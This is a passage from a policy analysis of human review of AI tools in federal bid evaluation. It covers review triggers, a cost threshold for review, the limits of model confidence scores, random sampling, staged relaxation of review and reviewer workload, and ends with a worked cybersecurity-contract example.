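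Timing could discourage companies as well. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* says agencies would aim to resolve these protests within 35 days, and Greenberg Traurig warns companies to keep GAO's separate filing deadline in mind. A company that uses an agency protest mainly to obtain the decision could find the error too late to take it to GAO.

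## How to decide where human review is required

Evaluators rarely have time to check every AI output thoroughly, and later reviews and bid protests catch only some of the remaining errors. An agency therefore has to decide before a competition which outputs a person must examine. Each review point needs a trigger, meaning a condition under which staff must stop and check an output. A useful trigger identifies outputs that are unusually likely to be wrong or would be unusually harmful if wrong.

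### Seven triggers and their blind spots

| Trigger | Reason to use it | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | Errors on larger contracts usually cost more | Harmful errors on cheap contracts, and one fault repeated across many of them |
| Degree of discretion | Tools and people both find judgment calls harder | Clerical outputs that can end an offeror's chances |
| Exclusion of an offeror | The harm is large and hard to undo | Undeserved strengths, and defects the tool failed to flag |
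| Model uncertainty | A tool may be wrong more often when it states low confidence | Errors stated with high confidence |
| Disagreement between a person and the AI | At least one of them may be wrong | Errors they share, including any the person copied from the tool |
| Random sampling | It measures errors where no other trigger applies | Most individual errors, because they fall outside the sample |
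| Change of model | Earlier test results may no longer hold | Updates the vendor doesn't announce, and new kinds of proposal |

Contract value is the easiest trigger for human review because purchasing rules already use dollar thresholds. But an AI tool is not obviously more likely to misread a $20 million proposal than a $200,000 one. Awarding a small contract for maintaining a dam's alarms to the wrong company could also do more harm than making the same mistake with a large furniture contract.

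Ranking tasks by how much discretion they involve is a better way to predict where errors will occur, but compliance flags then rank last, even though a false flag can eliminate a company from the competition. Reviewers are also assigned to the tasks where they have the most trouble telling whether the tool is wrong.

An agency worried about unfair exclusions might require human review only for adverse results. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes a similar approach at the Spanish research funder La Caixa. A language model scores grant proposals, and two experts quickly review the lowest-scoring ones. La Caixa rejects a proposal at this stage only if the model and both experts rate it as weak. All other proposals go on to three detailed expert reviews, so experts still closely examine any that the model scored too generously.

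Bid evaluation may have no such second review. If a tool credits the $18.5 million offeror with a monitoring centre it doesn't have, the $21 million offeror can lose, just as it could if the tool had invented a weakness in its proposal. A bid protest is also less likely to reveal the undeserved strength than the invented weakness. An agency that can check only half of its findings should check some strengths as well as weaknesses.

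Disagreement between an evaluator and the tool works as a trigger for review only if the evaluator reaches a view before seeing the tool's. Even then, it would trigger review constantly on subjective ratings. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on 4,000 social science proposals in which reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.2, where 1 means perfect agreement. If experts agree that little, a conflict between an evaluator and a tool is weak evidence that either is wrong. The trigger is more useful for facts, such as whether a proposal includes a night shift.

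When a tool overlooks a strength in a proposal, its output has nothing about that strength for a reviewer to examine, so most of these triggers can't catch omissions. Someone has to read at least part of each proposal without the tool's draft.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong and *L* the average loss from an uncorrected error. The expected loss from using the output without review is then *pL*.

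A review costs *c* in staff time. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The reviewer also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs, at a loss of *M* each, which adds (1 − *p*)*fM*. Review therefore pays when

*pL* > *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fM*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*c* + *fM*) / (*dL* + *fM*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a review takes about an hour and costs $100. An uncorrected error costs $20,000 on average, perhaps because it has a 4% chance of forcing the agency to repeat a $500,000 evaluation. Reviewers wrongly override 2% of correct outputs, and each wrongful override also costs $20,000. If reviewers catch half of the errors, review saves money when more than 4.8% of outputs are wrong. If they catch only a quarter, the threshold rises to 9.3%.

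In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a simpler rule for AI agents. An agent should hand a case to a person when its probability of error exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. With the same figures, that threshold is 0.5%. The rule assumes that the person always gets the case right, and without that assumption the threshold is almost ten times higher.

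Wrongful overrides cause more of that increase than missed errors do. If reviewers still caught only half the errors but never overrode a correct output, the threshold would fall from 4.8% to 1%. If they caught every error but kept making the same wrongful overrides, it would fall only to 2.5%. Training that only urges evaluators to be more sceptical could therefore make review less worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose a false exclusion costs $500,000, wrongly keeping an offeror costs $5,000 in extra evaluation, and a contracting officer who opens the file catches 90% of false flags. If the other figures stay the same, the threshold is about 0.04%, so the officer should check every exclusion unless fewer than one flag in 2,250 is wrong.

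An agency should estimate *p* separately for each kind of output. A tool with an average error rate of 3% might be wrong about 1% of certificates and 10% of staffing plans. If the agency compared only the average with the 4.8% threshold, it would check neither, even though the error rate for staffing plans is above the threshold.

The calculation applies only where the law leaves the agency a choice. A contracting officer must still sign the contract, and the source selection authority must still exercise independent judgment, even if the tool is almost never wrong. If a use counts as high-impact AI, OMB's minimum practices also apply.

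### When to bar a task instead

The formula supports less review at an agency with worse reviewers only if the agency has to use the tool. The agency can instead have people do the task without it.

Suppose 7% of the tool's draft findings are wrong. An evaluator working without the tool spends four hours on each finding, at a cost of $400, and gets 4% of them wrong. The other figures are the same as before, and all of them are illustrative.

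| Option | Expected cost per finding if reviewers catch 50% of errors | If they catch 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool's finding without review | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Review the tool's finding | $1,172 | $1,522 |
| Write the finding without the tool | $1,200 | $1,200 |

With the better reviewers, using the tool and checking its work costs slightly less than doing without it. With the weaker ones, review costs more than it saves, but leaving the tool's findings unchecked is still worse than not using it to draft them. Poor detection is therefore a reason to avoid using the tool for a task rather than a reason to skip review.

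An agency should also bar AI from a task if checking the output takes about as long as doing the work. To check an AI-recommended winner properly, an official has to redo the comparison between offerors, so the recommendation saves little time and may influence the official's own view.

### Whether a model's stated confidence can select the cases

If a tool could reliably flag its doubtful outputs, reviewers could concentrate on those. Builders of procurement tools want this feature. Nextgov's *Agentic AI just proved it can fix federal procurement* (2026), a commentary by an Amazon Web Services executive and a Transportation Department adviser, describes a test in which three AI agents assessed a mock $8.5 million proposal. The commentary praises the result but concedes that the system needs confidence scores "so reviewers know when to trust a finding".

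An agency can use a tool's confidence scores to decide which answers need human review if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones, even if the scores themselves are inaccurate. For example, a tool that gives its right answers 95% and its wrong answers 85% is overconfident, but the agency could review everything below 90%. A tool that gives every answer 95% and is right 80% of the time is also overconfident, and its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

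*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of whether AI systems are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In it, 16 systems answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated their confidence in each answer. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence between 56% and 71% of the time, depending on the system, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

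Even in the half of cases where each system was most confident, 16% to 26% of its answers were wrong. If a bid evaluation tool had error rates that high, then under the illustrative threshold of 4.8%, people would need to review the confident half too. But clinical audits are difficult, and a tool that checks for certificates should do much better.

Chatrath and colleagues also calculated what share of cases people would have to review for 76% of the final answers to be right, assuming that reviewers got 90% of their cases right. For most systems, the share was between 21% and 68%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 required people to review 39% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 30%, because Sonnet 5's confidence values better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no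 cutoff met the 76% target without sending every case to a person. An agency that compares tools only on accuracy could easily choose the one that requires more human review.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a test that looks more like reading proposals. Models from six companies had to answer questions by combining facts from a folder of financial documents, many of them irrelevant. Of the wrong answers, 72% came with a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100. A later audit found that the scoring had marked some correct answers wrong, and provisional rescoring lowered the share to about 50%.

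Sánchez's results for individual models show what a confidence cutoff would achieve. Under the original scoring, a person who reviewed every answer with a confidence below 90 would have seen only 5 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 123 answers, including 4 of its 26 wrong ones. For Claude Fable 5, the same cutoff would have sent 37 answers to review, including 14 of the 23 wrong answers that had a confidence score. The second result is useful, but nine of those errors would still go unchecked.

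A model's confidence can be a poor guide to which cases need human review. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify a writer's age from a passage. For five of them, confidence either had no relation to accuracy or was higher on the wrong answers, so people reviewing the low-confidence answers would have checked the wrong cases. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before attempting computer tasks, and all of them overestimated those chances by 13 to 41 percentage points.

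Confidence was more useful in other studies. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found that small models' confidence separated easy cases from hard ones well enough to route educational assessments, although one model would have escalated 47% of its decisions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the confidence of JEV, an AI model that grades other models' answers, helped locate its errors on most of the workloads tested. Confidence can help identify cases for review for some models and tasks, but a good result on educational assessments is little evidence that it will work on staffing plans.

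An agency might instead let the tool decide which cases to refer to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models this way, giving them the typical accuracy of each kind of prediction. Some models mostly acted without referral unless accuracy fell to nearly 50%, while others usually referred cases even when it was above 90%. Two versions of GPT-5 were at opposite ends of this range, so a routine switch between versions could greatly change how many cases reach a person. Including in GPT-5-mini's instructions how serious an error would be, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. The model still needed the accuracy figures, which an agency can get only by testing.

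The safest use of confidence scores for now is to add reviews, not to remove them. An agency that wants to use the scores to remove reviews can follow the procedure in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which chooses the cutoff using cases from the actual workload with known answers. If no cutoff is good enough, every case goes to the stronger reviewer. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) adds that using such a system requires a reason to believe its error rate will stay within a stated limit. A vendor's assurance that the scores are "calibrated" would not provide that reason for the proposals the agency reviews.

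Combining several signals may help identify which cases need human review. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool that refers a case to a person if its confidence is low, if the evidence in the notes does not support the diagnosis, or if the language of the notes makes errors more likely. A procurement tool could likewise refer any finding that the cited page does not support, even when the tool's confidence is high. This check would still miss a finding with a misleading citation.

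A second AI model can catch some of the first one's errors, but not those they share. JEV made 75 mistakes on one set of questions, and GPT-6 made 15 of the same ones, so passing the cases to GPT-6 could have corrected at most 60. Sánchez also found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, though the strength of the pattern depended heavily on the scoring.

### What a random sample can show

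The other triggers for human review all leave some outputs unchecked, and the agency needs to know how often those are wrong. It can estimate this by reviewing a random sample of them.

If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no errors is 0.99ⁿ. With 299 checks that chance falls just below 5%, so the agency has a 95% chance of meeting at least one error. More common errors require smaller samples:

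| Share of outputs that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of meeting an error | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one if reviewers notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The last column matters because a reviewer can open a wrong finding and approve it. Finding no errors in a sample of 299 therefore doesn't prove that fewer than 1% of findings are wrong. The agency also has to know how often its reviewers catch errors, which it can measure by slipping known errors into the sample and removing any that they miss before the findings are used.

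One competition may not produce 299 findings of the same kind. The agency can combine findings from several competitions, but only if the tool, its instructions and the type of proposal were similar. It should also keep separate counts for strengths and weaknesses, because a tool that rates proposals too generously can still have a low overall error rate.

Sampling does little to protect individual offerors. If staff check a random 10% of findings, they miss about 90% of the wrong ones. An agency should therefore rely on samples only where a single error is unlikely to do much damage.

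### Relaxing review in stages

An agency doesn't yet know the error rate of a new tool, so it can start by reviewing everything and review less as evidence accumulates. Utah is doing this with an AI system from Nolla Health that writes acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

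The first stage is too short to reveal rare errors. Even if the physicians could catch every mistake and found none in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. It is sensible to accept that uncertainty for acne creams, but not for a tool that can exclude companies from a $20 million competition.

In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and a random 10% or so of later ones, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each type of task separately is a good idea for procurement too, because a tool's success at finding missing certificates doesn't show that it can assess staffing plans. George Mason University expects agencies to adopt AI first for administrative work, then for analysis, and only later for qualitative judgments. Agencies should require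 separate results for each step.

Agencies also need rules for going back to full review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the uses in its written proposal and requires all parties to sign any amendment. A procurement contract could similarly prohibit the vendor from changing the model during an evaluation without the agency's consent. Under a distinction drawn by Chatrath and colleagues, an agency can recalculate from existing results if it changes only its reliability target or its estimate of review costs, but it has to run the tests again if the model, its tools or the kind of case changes.

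Someone without a stake in the tool should decide when to relax human review. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports health law scholar Michelle Mello's concern that Doctronic's pilot had published little about its performance and had no plans for an independent evaluation. Without an independent evaluation, passing 250 cases may show only that the pilot has reached the next stage of its schedule.

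The agency must also define what counts as review. Draft Utah legislation from November would require a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The equivalent in source selection would be for a human reviewer to check each finding against the proposal it concerns before the finding enters the record. By that standard, checking a weekly sample is a way to monitor the tool, but it leaves the findings outside the sample unreviewed.

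### Planning for reviewers' time

Human review is useful only if reviewers have enough time to do it well. In August 2025, Josh Gruenbaum, who leads GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, said he wanted one contracting officer to handle "a much bigger load" with new AI tools. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA's To-Do List by December* (2025) reports that GSA would treat more contracts per officer as a measure of success. That goal conflicts with careful review unless the tools save more time than the checks take. An agency that counts contracts per officer should also count the hours each officer spends checking AI outputs.

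When time is short, the order of review should depend on more than how likely each output is to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking outputs by the chance of error multiplied by its severity and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With time to review only 144 answers, even a perfect ranking would leave 216 of the 360 wrong ones unreviewed. Their method reached about 102 errors that had a definite correction, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk alone.

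At that level of capacity, however, the new ranking left out every error that overstated how far a claim applied, because the researchers had scored those errors as hard to correct. A procurement team using the same method might fix every wrong staff count but leave sweeping statements such as "the approach does not address surge demand" unchanged. The team should reserve some time for errors that are hard to correct but could decide the award.

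Agencies should estimate how many hours the required checks will take before they set the award date. If the checks don't fit, the agency can add reviewers or move the date. Barring the AI tool from some tasks may not help, because evaluators would then have to do that work themselves. Shortening each check would keep the schedule intact on paper, but it would also lower the error detection rate that the plan depends on.

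### Review points for a cybersecurity competition

Suppose six companies submit proposals of about 300 pages each for the $20 million cybersecurity contract. The agency has tested an AI tool on an earlier competition, where the tool got 7% of its draft findings wrong and evaluators caught half of the errors that the agency planted. All figures are hypothetical.

The agency lets the tool check compliance and draft findings, because reviewing the findings is worth the effort at those rates. It bars the tool from drafting ratings or recommending a winner. Evaluators can use AI summaries to find relevant pages, but they can't base a finding on a summary.

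| Review point | What the reviewer does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 flags that could exclude an offeror | The contracting officer searches the whole proposal for the missing item, then decides whether to ask for it, waive it or exclude the offeror | 8 hours |
| A random 59 of the 300 requirements that the tool marked as met | Evaluators compare the proposal with the requirement | 10 hours |
| The monitoring and staffing sections of every proposal, 360 pages in total | An evaluator lists strengths and weaknesses before anyone opens the tool's drafts | 12 hours |
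| All 120 draft findings, including strengths | An evaluator in the relevant field reads the cited page and the section around it, then records a decision with a page reference | 120 hours |
| About 15 factual disagreements between an evaluator and the tool | A second evaluator reads the proposal without seeing either answer | 15 hours |
| The 10 or so findings on which the tradeoff depends | The source selection authority opens the proposals | 10 hours |
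| Any change to the model | Staff run the new version on all six proposals and review every finding that changes | Not known in advance |

The agency checks only a sample of the requirements marked as met because each error there does less harm. Suppose an error costs $5,000, a wrongful override costs the same, a check takes ten minutes, and evaluators catch 90% of errors. Review then saves money only if the tool is wrong more than 2.5% of the time, but in testing it was wrong 1% of the time. If the evaluators find several errors in the sample, they check the other 241 requirements, which takes another 40 hours.

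Two people now have to review the false weakness about overnight staffing. The evaluator who reads the staffing sections first will probably list the two night analysts on page 143, which contradicts the tool's draft. That evaluator should also find the monitoring system on page 240 that the tool overlooked. An undeserved strength for the cheaper offeror gets the same check as a weakness. The plan is least likely to catch strengths that the tool misses outside the monitoring and staffing sections, so the agency should change which sections the first evaluator reads from one competition to the next.

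The evaluators' share of this work is 157 hours. Four evaluators with 40 hours each for checking would have three hours left, too little to check a second set of findings if the vendor updates the model halfway through. The agency should therefore have the vendor freeze the model version until award, or schedule time to check the findings again.
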